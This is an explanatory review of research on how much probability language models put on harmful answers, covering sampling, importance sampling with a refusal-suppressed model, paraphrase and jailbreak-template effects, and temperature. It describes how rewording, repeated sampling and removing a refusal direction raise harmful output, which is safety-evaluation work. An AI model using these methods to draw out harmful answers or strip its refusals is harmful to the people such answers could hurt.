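# Do harmful model outputs live in the low-probability tail or the high-probability centre?

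## What tail and centre mean for a language model's answers

A language model is a computer program that assigns some probability to every answer that could follow a prompt (the question or instruction a user types). A chatbot draws its reply at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. Some possible replies are harmful, such as workable instructions for a crime or a convincing piece of fake news. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such content, and a common view is that this training makes harmful replies rare but still possible. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write that undesirable outputs are frequent in a freshly trained model and that later training makes them atypical, "pushing them toward the tails of the distribution of outputs".

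The tail of a distribution holds little of the probability, and the centre holds most of it. A tail-selective safety method, which changes or removes only the unlikely outputs, might succeed if harmful answers are in the tail, but it misses them if they are in the centre. However, "in the tail" can mean at least three things for a language model, and the same set of answers can be in the tail under one meaning and in the centre under another.

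### From next tokens to whole answers

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, by what is known as the chain rule:

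p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here y₁ is the first token of the answer, y₂ the second, and n the answer's length. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that converting scores to probabilities never yields exactly zero. Every token therefore has some positive probability, and so does every text, including every harmful one. The open question is how much probability the harmful texts hold. A high probability means that a text is typical of what the model learned from, but it doesn't indicate quality, because the basic training objective doesn't refer to whether the text is true or safe.

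A model trained only to predict text in this way is a base model. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) compare base models with "aligned" ones, which are trained further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. Safety training is the part of this later training meant to make a model decline a request or answer it safely. Yang, Li and Holtzman found that the later training as a whole leaves a model with far fewer plausible next tokens. They measure this with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, where entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes.

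Which token a model writes depends on the decoding method as well as the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.45 comes up 45% of the time. A setting called temperature (T) reshapes the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. Model vendors and makers of inference software mostly set default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026).

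Raising every probability in a distribution to the same power in order to sharpen it is called tempering, and it keeps the outcomes in the same order. Tilting is a different operation: it multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on some reward, and so it can lift an unlikely answer above a likely one. (Temperature works one token at a time. It keeps the order of the candidates at each step, though not always the order of whole answers.)

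Truncation sampling throws away unlikely tokens before the draw. Three versions are common:

- top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, however much or little probability they hold;
- top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set grows when the model is uncertain;
- min-p drops any token that falls below a chosen fraction of the top token's probability.

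One reason to truncate is that small probabilities add up over a long text. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Pure sampling is then almost certain to pick at least one of them over 500 tokens. Below, "probability" means the model's own probability at temperature 1 and without truncation, unless stated otherwise.

### Judges and harmful mass

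Researchers also have to decide which answers count as harmful. They usually leave this to a judge, which is a classifier or a second language model that labels each answer harmful or safe, but judges disagree. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers, which two models had given under one automated attack. Depending on the judge and the model, the share of answers labelled harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The judges differed partly because some counted any answer that was not a refusal as harmful, while others counted only text that could plausibly do harm. They also made errors. For one of the models, one judge flagged 34 answers that the annotator had labelled safe, and 32 of those looked like refusals, mostly of requests about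 bombs or weapons. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language-model judges on 6,442 human-verified samples and found that, on average, they do only slightly better than a coin flip when the answers come from adversarial attacks.

With a judge in place, the harmful mass for a prompt is the total probability of all the answers that the judge would call harmful. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, write it as a sum over all answers of up to L tokens:

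H(x, M, J) = sum of p(y | x) over every answer y for which J(x, y) = 1

where M is the model that supplies the probabilities and J is the judge, which returns 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The same quantity goes by other names. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it query-risk, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define an "elicitation probability" that covers any behaviour of interest, harmful or not.

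Most published safety tests instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful. They often use a single greedy answer to each request. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a small tree of possible continuations in which the greedy path ends in a safe refusal. A test that used only the greedy answer would pass this prompt, even though the harmful continuations on the other branches have a total probability of 0.28.

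Even a few judge errors can badly distort an estimate of harmful mass. If a judge mistakes a model's most common refusal wording for a harmful answer, all the probability of that wording is counted as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in a hundred also can't detect a harmful mass of one in ten thousand, because its false flags would outnumber the harmful answers by about a hundred to one.

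### Three claims that share a name

"Harmful outputs are in the tail" can be any of these claims:

- The harmful mass is small. Draw an answer at random and it will seldom be harmful.
- Each harmful text has a low likelihood. No particular harmful answer, word for word, is at all probable.
- The harmful next token ranks low. At some step on the way to a harmful answer, the model has to write a token that stands far down its list.

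A model can be likely to give a harmful answer even when each particular harmful answer is very unlikely. Suppose a user asks for something harmful and the model has exactly 1,000,001 possible answers. One is a refusal, always in the same wording, with probability 0.4. The other million are harmful and differ from one another in small ways, and each has probability 0.0000006. The total probability of a harmful answer is then 0.6, although the refusal is the most likely single answer.

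The refusal is the mode, the single most probable answer. It is more than 600,000 times as likely as any one harmful text, so the claim about text likelihood holds. The claim about harmful mass is false, because six in ten sampled answers are harmful. Harmful answers are therefore the centre as a group, although each individual text is in the tail.

Token rank depends on how the harmful texts begin, which the example leaves open. If all million open with the same word, that word has probability 0.6 and ranks first. Greedy decoding then produces a harmful answer, although the mode is a refusal. Greedy decoding only approximates the mode because it picks the most probable next token at each step, without accounting for how the probability is later divided among a million texts. If the harmful texts instead open with a thousand different words, each with probability 0.0006, the refusal's first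 word ranks first, greedy decoding produces the refusal, and the harmful openings rank from 2nd to 1,001st.

In that second version, truncating at the first word gives very different results depending on the rule. Top-k with k = 40 keeps the refusal and 39 harmful openings, and the chance of a harmful answer falls from 60% to about 5.5%. Top-p with p = 0.95 keeps 917 of the harmful openings to reach 95% of the probability, and the chance stays near 58%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 discards every token with a probability below 0.02, which eliminates the harmful answers. All three rules cut "the tail" based on token rank or token probability, without measuring the total probability of harmful answers.

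Conversely, the mode can be harmful even when almost all of the probability mass is on safe answers. For example, if one harmful text has a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.99 is spread over many millions of safe answers, none with a probability above one in a million, the mode is harmful but the harmful mass is 1%.

Jones and colleagues used the same three quantities to estimate how likely a query was to draw out dangerous instructions: the probability of one specific harmful text, the probability of one keyword within that text, and the probability that a sampled answer contains useful instructions. The first takes a single pass through the model, but it may not reflect how likely useful instructions are in any wording. The keyword probability takes equally little compute and is higher, but it assumes that the attacker can write the start of the answer for the model. The third is closest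 to what they wanted to know, but estimating it by plain repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. They used the first two for most of their experiments. A probability reported for "a harmful output" can therefore be any of the three, and it is worth checking which.

### The mode is often a rare answer

Information theory has long distinguished the most probable outcome from the outcomes that together hold most of the probability. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 0.08%. Sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads are each less likely, but there are so many that together they account for over 53% of the probability.

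Real models behave the same way, and the best-documented case is machine translation. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 translations of each test sentence from several systems. On text like the training data, the distinct translations in each sample covered 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On unfamiliar text in the pairs with little training data (English with Nepali or Sinhala), they covered less than 1%. For those pairs, the output of beam search, a standard way to approximate the mode, appeared among the 1,000 draws for fewer than one sentence in ten.

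Stahlberg and Byrne had shown earlier that the mode of such translation systems, their single most probable output, is often the empty string. Eikema and Aziz found that sampling rarely produces it. When the empty string appeared among the 1,000 samples, it appeared about once. These systems are a real example of the reverse case above, where the mode is a bad answer that people who sample will almost never see.

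It is less clear how well this applies to refusals, because they are much more uniform than translations. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5, under greedy decoding, refused 91 harmful prompts in one benchmark, and that 87 of those refusals opened with the same words. It is therefore plausible that a single wording has a probability of 0.4, though the rest of the sentence may differ even when the opening is the same.

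Dorman and colleagues found that an unwanted behaviour can have a small total probability even when some individual texts showing it have a high probability. They used a tiny model trained on children's stories and treated hard-to-read text as the unwanted behaviour. Ordinary sampling rarely produces such text, but when they steered the sampling towards it, some of the least readable completions had high probability as individual texts. Many were one syllable repeated dozens of times. Once a loop like that has started, each further repeat is presumably close to certain, so the product of the token probabilities hardly falls.

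### Why length gets in the way

Every token has a probability below 1, so each token added to a text lowers the probability of the whole. If the most likely token has probability 0.45 at every step, a text that always uses it has a probability of about 0.0037 after seven steps, or one draw in 270. After 100 steps, the probability is below one in 10³⁴. A long, predictable text can still be more probable than a short, strange one, but among answers of ordinary fluency, shorter ones are more probable.

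Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, so a fixed cut-off for what counts as an unlikely text doesn't work. Refusals tend to be short and harmful instructions long. If tokens have a typical probability of 0.8, a 12-token refusal has a probability of about 0.07, and a 200-token answer has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰, whether it explains how to pick a lock or how to bake bread. A cut-off of one in a million would put every long answer in the tail, including the harmless ones.

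Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, deal with this by making the bar depend on length. They pose what they call the jailbreak oracle problem, a jailbreak being an answer that gets past a model's safety training: for a given model, prompt, decoding method and judge, is there any harmful answer whose likelihood reaches a threshold? For an answer of n tokens the threshold is

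τ(n) = ε × Lₙ

where Lₙ is the average probability of the first n tokens of an answer sampled from the model, and the tester chooses ε. With ε = 1, a harmful text has to be as likely as a typical answer of its own length. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the setting they mostly use, it may be ten thousand times less likely. In their experiments a lower ε turned up more jailbreaks.

That removes the effect of length, but the test still applies to single texts. Lin and colleagues describe ε = 10⁻⁴ as corresponding to jailbreaks that may appear once in every 10,000 generations. This does not follow from the definition, because how often harm appears depends on how many harmful texts there are as well as on how likely each one is. In the toy case, with all answers of equal length and only complete answers counted, the average probability of a sampled answer is 0.4 × 0.4 plus a negligible remainder, or about 0.16,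 so the threshold is 0.000016. Each harmful text is about 27 times less likely than that, so the oracle would report that no jailbreak exists even though 60% of answers to the prompt are harmful. The danger of missing harm in this way is probably smaller in practice, since Lin and colleagues estimate Lₙ from harmless prompts, whose answers are likely to be more varied and so to give a lower threshold. But a negative result from such a test describes only the likelihood of individual texts and puts no limit on harmful mass.

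### Rare prompts and rare answers

Some papers on rare outputs study rarity across prompts, not across the outputs sampled for one prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, uses greedy decoding, so each prompt has exactly one output. It estimates the probability that a randomly drawn prompt makes the model produce a given token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps that set-up and studies events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Under greedy decoding, the harmful mass for any single prompt is either 0 or 1.

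Angell and colleagues distinguish the distribution of inputs that draw out harm from the distribution of outputs for one input, and they observe that most safety evaluation has worked on the first. Whether harmful answers lie in the tail or the centre is a question about the second. Once a model is in use, the number of harmful answers depends on both. If it receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it produces one harmful answer a day on average. The average is about the same if one query always gets a harmful answer and the other 999,999 almost never do. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit harmful answers. An average over many prompts can therefore hide a prompt whose harmful answers are at the centre of its own output distribution.

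The question in the title then becomes two questions that an experiment can address. For a given model, prompt and judge, how large is the harmful mass, and is the mode harmful? The harmful mass is a number between 0 and 1, and no natural line on that scale divides tail from centre, though a harmful mass above one half is the centre on any reading. Researchers can usually answer the second question only by proxy, using the greedy answer in place of the mode, because they can't search exhaustively for the mode.

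Both answers hold for only one decoding setting at a time, since temperature and truncation change the distribution the model samples from. Sampling gives an unbiased but coarse estimate of the probability of a harmful answer. If the true probability is 0.001, a tester who draws 100 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

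## How much probability harmful answers hold

The most direct way to measure harmful mass is to put the same request to a model many times and count the harmful answers. If the harmful mass is p and the draws are independent, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every draw is safe. With p at one in a million, 5,000 draws have a 0.5% chance of producing a harmful answer, and a million draws have a 63% chance. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in an evaluation and then works after perhaps a million attempts in real use.

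A sample of 10,000 answers is large for safety testing. It will almost certainly include a harmful answer if the harmful mass is 0.001, but the chance falls to 63% if the mass is 0.0001 and to about 10% if it is 0.00001. If all 10,000 answers are safe, the tester can be 95% confident that the harmful mass is below 0.0003, but can't tell 0.0001 from zero. If exactly one answer is harmful, the 95% confidence interval is still wide, running from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

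### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests. They took the requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and posed them without jailbreaks. The five models they tested are small, safety-trained and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. A classifier built for the benchmark scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The researchers also scored one greedy answer to each request.

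| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 0.3% figure for Olmo-3-7B represents a single request. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more once the sample passed 1,000 answers per request.

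The right-hand column shows a share of requests, not harmful mass, so a request counts the same whether one of its 10,000 answers was harmful or 9,000 were. On a subset of 100 requests with only 100 answers each, at least one answer was harmful for 11% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 17% to Qwen2.5-7B and 5% to Phi-4. A request with a harmful mass of 0.03 would produce at least one harmful answer in 100 draws about 95% of the time. So for most of these requests the harmful mass is probably below a few per cent, although for Llama and Qwen it is usually large enough to produce a harmful answer in 10,000 draws. That puts the harmful answers to most plain requests in the tail, measured by total probability.

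An older model did worse with far fewer samples. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. None of their three judges found any harm when the model gave one answer per request, but when it gave 100, a language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The software ran at its default temperature of 0.8 with top-k (k = 40) and top-p (p = 0.9) truncation, so the harmful answers didn't depend on low-ranked tokens.

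### Judge errors multiply with the number of samples

The figure of one half depends on the judge. For the same experiment, a check that counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success gave 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and an informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%. Some answers that passed the phrase check were incoherent text containing words from the request.

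Repeated sampling makes a judge's false alarms more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of safe answers, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in K answers is 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, with 50 answers per request, a judge with a 1% error rate would report success on 39.5% of requests even if every answer was safe.

At 10,000 answers per request, a much smaller error rate, about one false flag in 7,400 safe answers, would by itself produce the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The results for Olmo-3-7B are some evidence against this explanation. The same judge flagged nothing for 82% of the requests to Olmo, so if its errors are spread evenly over requests, its false-flag rate on Olmo's answers can't be much above one in 50,000. Llama's answers may be harder to judge. But the flagged Llama answer that Angell and colleagues print is a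 real failure. It first warns that forging identity documents is illegal, then starts to list the steps.

On answers to jailbreak prompts, the ensemble of judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passed 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its designers had tuned it to miss as little harm as possible, which tends to raise the number of false alarms. For a judge with a false-flag rate f that catches a share t of the harmful answers, the measured rate is

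measured rate = t × H + f × (1 − H)

where H is the true harmful mass. With t = 0.836 and f = 0.379, a harmful mass of zero gives a measured rate of 38%, and a harmful mass of 0.1 gives 42%. A tester who knows t and f can solve for H, but near zero an error of one percentage point in f moves the answer by about two points. A judge like this can help to compare systems, which is how the benchmark uses it, but not to measure rare harm.

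Checking that a judge is accurate enough to measure rare harm takes a lot of human labelling. To show with 95% confidence that its false-flag rate is below one in 10,000, people would have to label about 30,000 safe answers, and the judge would have to flag none of them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated evaluator against 600 human-labelled responses, of which only the safe ones can reveal a false flag. Even if all 600 had been safe and the evaluator had made no mistakes, the check could only have shown that the rate was below about one in 200.

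Counting harmful answers, rather than checking whether there was at least one, makes the estimate less sensitive to the judge's errors. Suppose a judge flags 40 of 10,000 answers and its false-flag rate is one in 10,000. About one of the 40 flags is then false, which hardly changes the estimate. If the judge flags only one answer, that flag could easily be the false one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that evaluations become more reliable when testers collect several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), only 59% and 54% of the flagged answers in two checked subsets were harmful. The gap between one sample and many remained after correcting for these false flags, because most runs had several flagged answers.

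### Estimating rare harm with importance sampling

Most answers in a plain sample are refusals, which add little information about how rare harmful answers are. Importance sampling is an old statistical method for such cases. It draws samples from a second distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution. Angell and colleagues apply it to harmful answers in a three-step derivation.

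Start from the definition of harmful mass, with p(y) for the tested model's probability of answer y and J(y) for the judge's label of 1 or 0:

H = sum of p(y) × J(y)

Take a second model that gives each answer the probability q(y), and multiply and divide each term by q(y). Nothing changes, provided that q(y) is above zero wherever p(y) × J(y) is:

H = sum of q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × J(y)

This is now the average value of [p(y) / q(y)] × J(y) over answers drawn from the second model. So draw k answers y₁, …, yₖ from the second model and take the average:

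estimate of H = (1/k) × sum of [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] × J(yᵢ)

Each answer's weight is p/q, so an answer that the second model gives 300 times as often as the first gets a weight of 1/300.

Suppose a model can give a refusal or one of two harmful answers, A and B. The harmful answers have a combined probability of 0.001. A second, unsafe model gives a harmful answer half the time.

| Answer | Probability p in the tested model | Probability q in the unsafe model | Weight p/q |
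|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.5 | not needed, since J = 0 |
| Harmful A | 0.0008 | 0.3 | 0.00267 |
| Harmful B | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

Ten draws from the unsafe model might give five refusals, three As and two Bs. The weights of the five harmful answers add up to 0.01, and dividing by ten gives 0.001, the true value. A less typical ten, with six refusals, one A and three Bs, gives 0.00057, which is still the right order of magnitude. The typical error with ten draws is about 37% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 7,500 draws to be that precise, and ten plain draws would include no harmful answers 99% of the time.

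The method goes wrong when the unsafe model rarely gives a harmful answer that the tested model does give. If q for answer B were one in a million, nearly every run would miss B and underestimate the probability of harmful answers. In a rare run that did draw B, its weight would be 200, so with ten draws the estimated probability would be 20 or more, far above the maximum of 1. The estimate is still right on average over many runs, but that doesn't help someone who has only one.

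Long answers cause a related problem because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. If the tested model gives each token a probability 5% higher than the unsafe model does, the weight of a 200-token answer is about 17,000.

Angell and colleagues make their unsafe model by weakening the tested model's refusal direction, a direction in its internal activations whose removal suppresses refusals. They then bring the unsafe model closer to the original in two ways. They can mix some of the original model's probability into every next-token choice, which limits each token's ratio. If the original's share is one tenth, no ratio can exceed ten. They can also let the unsafe model write only the first few tokens and have the original model write the rest. After the switch, p and q are the same, so the later tokens don't change the weight.

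In theory, the best second model would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the tested model. Every weight would then equal H, so one draw would be enough to find H. Building that model requires already knowing the harmful answers and their total probability, so Angell and colleagues try to approximate it. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, mixing share and switch point that come closest, then use those settings for every request.

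Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. They can estimate a total probability of harm of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and the method also worked for sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and made-up facts. The reduction in draws is far smaller than in the example above, as expected when the unsafe model is only roughly right and the answers are long. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples had produced no harm, so it supports the estimates only down to about one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and plain sampling could not feasibly confirm them.

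Importance sampling also fails if samples from the second distribution never include the harmful case. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output, yet the output's probability is easy to work out by treating the hash as random. ARC is therefore interested in methods that fit a distribution to a model's internal activations and extrapolate from it, although importance sampling did better in ARC's tests on very small models.

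A tester can also extrapolate from the outputs by mixing the next-token scores of the original model and the unsafe variant, sampling from the mixture, and gradually raising the original's share from 0 to 1. Harmful answers are common at first and become rarer as the share rises. If the logarithm of the harmful mass falls in a straight line, the tester can measure it where harm is still common and extend the line. For example, a harmful mass of 0.3 at a share of 0.5 and of 0.03 at a share of 0.7 would imply about 0.001 for the original model. However, the line isn't guaranteed to be straight. Like importance sampling, the method can also miss harmful answers that the original model gives but the unsafe variant doesn't.

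### The same request in other words

The estimate takes little compute for each prompt, so researchers can test how much the wording matters. Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 to paraphrase each StrongREJECT request 25 times, without asking it to write attacks. Grok-3 refused four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309.

Rewording a request often changed the harmful mass by several orders of magnitude. In the most striking example, a request about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.00000013 for the original wording to 0.28 for the worst of the 25 paraphrases, a factor of about two million. For Phi-4 it rose from about 0.000001 to 0.19, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.0002 to 0.45.

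These figures are for the worst of 25 wordings, so they overstate the typical effect of a single rephrasing. Plain sampling can't check some of the figures, including the low one for Llama. The high figures are easy to check, since a harmful mass of 0.28 should give about 28 harmful answers in 100 draws, and plain sampling from the worst paraphrases agreed with the estimates. On a subset of 100 requests, 100 draws produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of the original requests to Llama-3.1-8B and for 61% of their worst paraphrases. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

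Angell and colleagues describe the paraphrases as generally equivalent in meaning, but some are a little milder. In one example, a user wants to dispute a card payment to trick a shop, and the paraphrase leaves out the trick. A model that answers the milder version more often is partly responding to a different request. But many of the other pairs differ only in synonyms and word order, so whether harmful answers are in the tail depends on the particular wording. On the same topic, harmful answers can be deep in the tail for one user and make up nearly half of all answers for another.

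### From a few hundred prompts to a deployment

Since the harmful mass varies so much between prompts, a developer would like to know the worst value among prompts that nobody has tested yet. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose harmful mass is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of wordings have a harmful mass above 0.1, then 100 new wordings have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% fairly well. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so wordings of the same request could fall on both sides, which makes the test weaker evidence about requests on new topics.

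This formula can't forecast far beyond the test set, because F contains no information about rarer prompts. Jones and colleagues extrapolate instead. They find that the logarithm of the highest harmful mass expected among n prompts shrinks towards zero as a power of n. If the mass is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies the exponent by the same factor. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a harmful mass of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast for the worst in 10,000 is then about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.002, and for the worst in 100,000 about 0.017.

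They fit this line to the ten highest values in the test set. The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The theory shows that the largest values of many distributions behave in one of only three ways.

To test the extreme-value method, researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for two Claude models and their base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were large enough to bring the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts in the sample, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34%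 for the extreme-value method.

Most of those tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues measured the total probability of harmful answers by sampling Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times on each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts were right about whether this probability would exceed 0.5 on the worst prompt in 75% of cases. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword specific to the substance, so a refusal that mentioned the word would also have counted.

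Differences between requests also affect how fast the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. In Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, each request has its own success probability under a given attack, and a flexible curve called a Beta distribution describes how these probabilities vary. It follows that the share of requests that have resisted every attempt falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts:

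share resisting N attempts ≈ share resisting n attempts × (n/N)^α

Here α is a number fitted to the data, and a small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero. Suppose that 40% of requests have produced no harmful answer after 100 attempts. With α = 0.4, about 16% would still have produced none after 1,000, compared with only about one in 10,000 if every request had the same success probability. Applying an average harmful mass to all requests would therefore overstate how many of them eventually produce a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was under 2 percentage points, against about 12 for the baseline.

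### Harm among the most likely tokens

The sampling methods measure the total probability of harmful answers, but they don't show whether those answers begin with likely or unlikely words. Kapoor and colleagues examine likely openings using a method they call bounded continuation analysis. At each step, it extends every opening with the most probable next tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two tokens. After eight steps, there are at most 256 openings. A language model then labels each opening harmful or safe, and the estimate is the total probability of the harmful ones.

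The method counts probability on discarded tokens as unknown and doesn't redistribute it among the remaining openings. If two tokens covered 99% of the probability at every step, the tree would hold at least 0.99⁸, or 92%, of the total. It can hold much less when the two-token limit applies before coverage reaches 99%.

Kapoor and colleagues tested four models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and none gave a harmful greedy answer to any of them. The estimated probability mass on harmful answers was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. The highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest, even though the greedy test showed no difference between the models.

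All of this harm, including the small amounts found for Qwen and Llama, lies on paths where every token ranked first or second at its step, so none of it is in the tail by token rank. A rule that deletes unlikely tokens but keeps the top two at each step would leave these openings available. For Mistral, the harmful mass would mean that about one answer in five starts out harmful, even though the greedy answer is always a refusal. The method can't find answers that start with a third-ranked token, so it can't show how much more harm there is further down the list.

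The main doubt is whether eight tokens, or five or six words, are enough to judge. They can show that the model has started to comply, but not whether the full answer is useful or ends in a warning. Kapoor and colleagues compared their estimates with 100 full answers to each of 540 prompts, scored by a different judge. Prompts with higher estimates tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73, where 1 would mean identical orderings. But all 540 prompts were requests inside jailbreak templates, so the comparison doesn't directly check the figure of 0.211 for plain requests to Mistral.

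A second experiment suggests that the estimate is good enough to show where harm is likely, but often wrong about which prompt will work. The researchers used it to guide an automated search for jailbreaks against a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. The search found at least one working prompt in 73.3% of runs. When it also had to choose its best prompt by the estimate alone, the chosen prompt worked in only 31.7% of runs.

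Jailbreak templates raised the estimates sharply. With the worst of 18 templates used for each request, the harmful mass was about 0.91 for both Qwen models, 0.78 for Mistral and 0.14 for Llama. Harmful openings had therefore become the high-probability centre for every model except Llama. Mistral had by far the most harmful mass on plain requests but less than the Qwen models under attack, so the models' ranking on plain requests doesn't predict their ranking under attack.

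### How far the figures carry

The open models in these experiments have about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, and only models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. The closest model to the frontier in these measurements, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is several generations old.

The results show no simple trend with size that could be extended to larger models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than its smaller relative, Llama-3.2-1B. But with 10,000 samples, Olmo-3-7B gave harmful answers to 17.9% of requests and Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, to 63.9%. Phi-4 is twice the size of Olmo-3-7B and did worse. Training seems to matter at least as much as size, though five models from four developers are too few to separate their effects.

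Access to the model limits who can make these measurements. Importance sampling with a steered model requires the model's parameters, and bounded continuation analysis requires its next-token probabilities. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a commercial model have to rely on repeated sampling. They need about 30,000 answers to a single wording, all safe, to put the probability of a harmful answer below one in 10,000. The model's developer has the parameters and could look for harmful answers that rare with a few hundred samples per prompt.

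## How temperature and truncation change the rate of harmful answers

Whoever deploys a model chooses its temperature and truncation rule, and either can change the probability of a harmful answer even when the model and prompt stay the same. The direction of the change is also a clue to where harmful answers are in the distribution. Raising the temperature moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, so it should make harmful answers more common if they begin with unlikely tokens and less common if they begin with the most likely one.

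### Temperature divides the log-odds

Suppose that the first token settles whether a model refuses or complies, and that only two tokens are possible. Complying has probability p at temperature 1, and refusing has probability 1 − p. At temperature T both are raised to the power 1/T, and the rescaling cancels out of their ratio:

odds of complying at temperature T = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/T)

Taking logarithms turns the power into a simple division:

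log-odds at temperature T = (log-odds at temperature 1) / T

If the probability p of complying is 5% at T = 1, the odds are 1 to 19, or 0.0526. At T = 2, the odds become their square root, 0.229, which is a probability of 18.7%. At T = 0.5, they become their square, 0.0028, which is a probability of 0.28%.

| Chance of complying at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 3.1% |
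| 5% | 0.28% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 55.1% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 81.3% |

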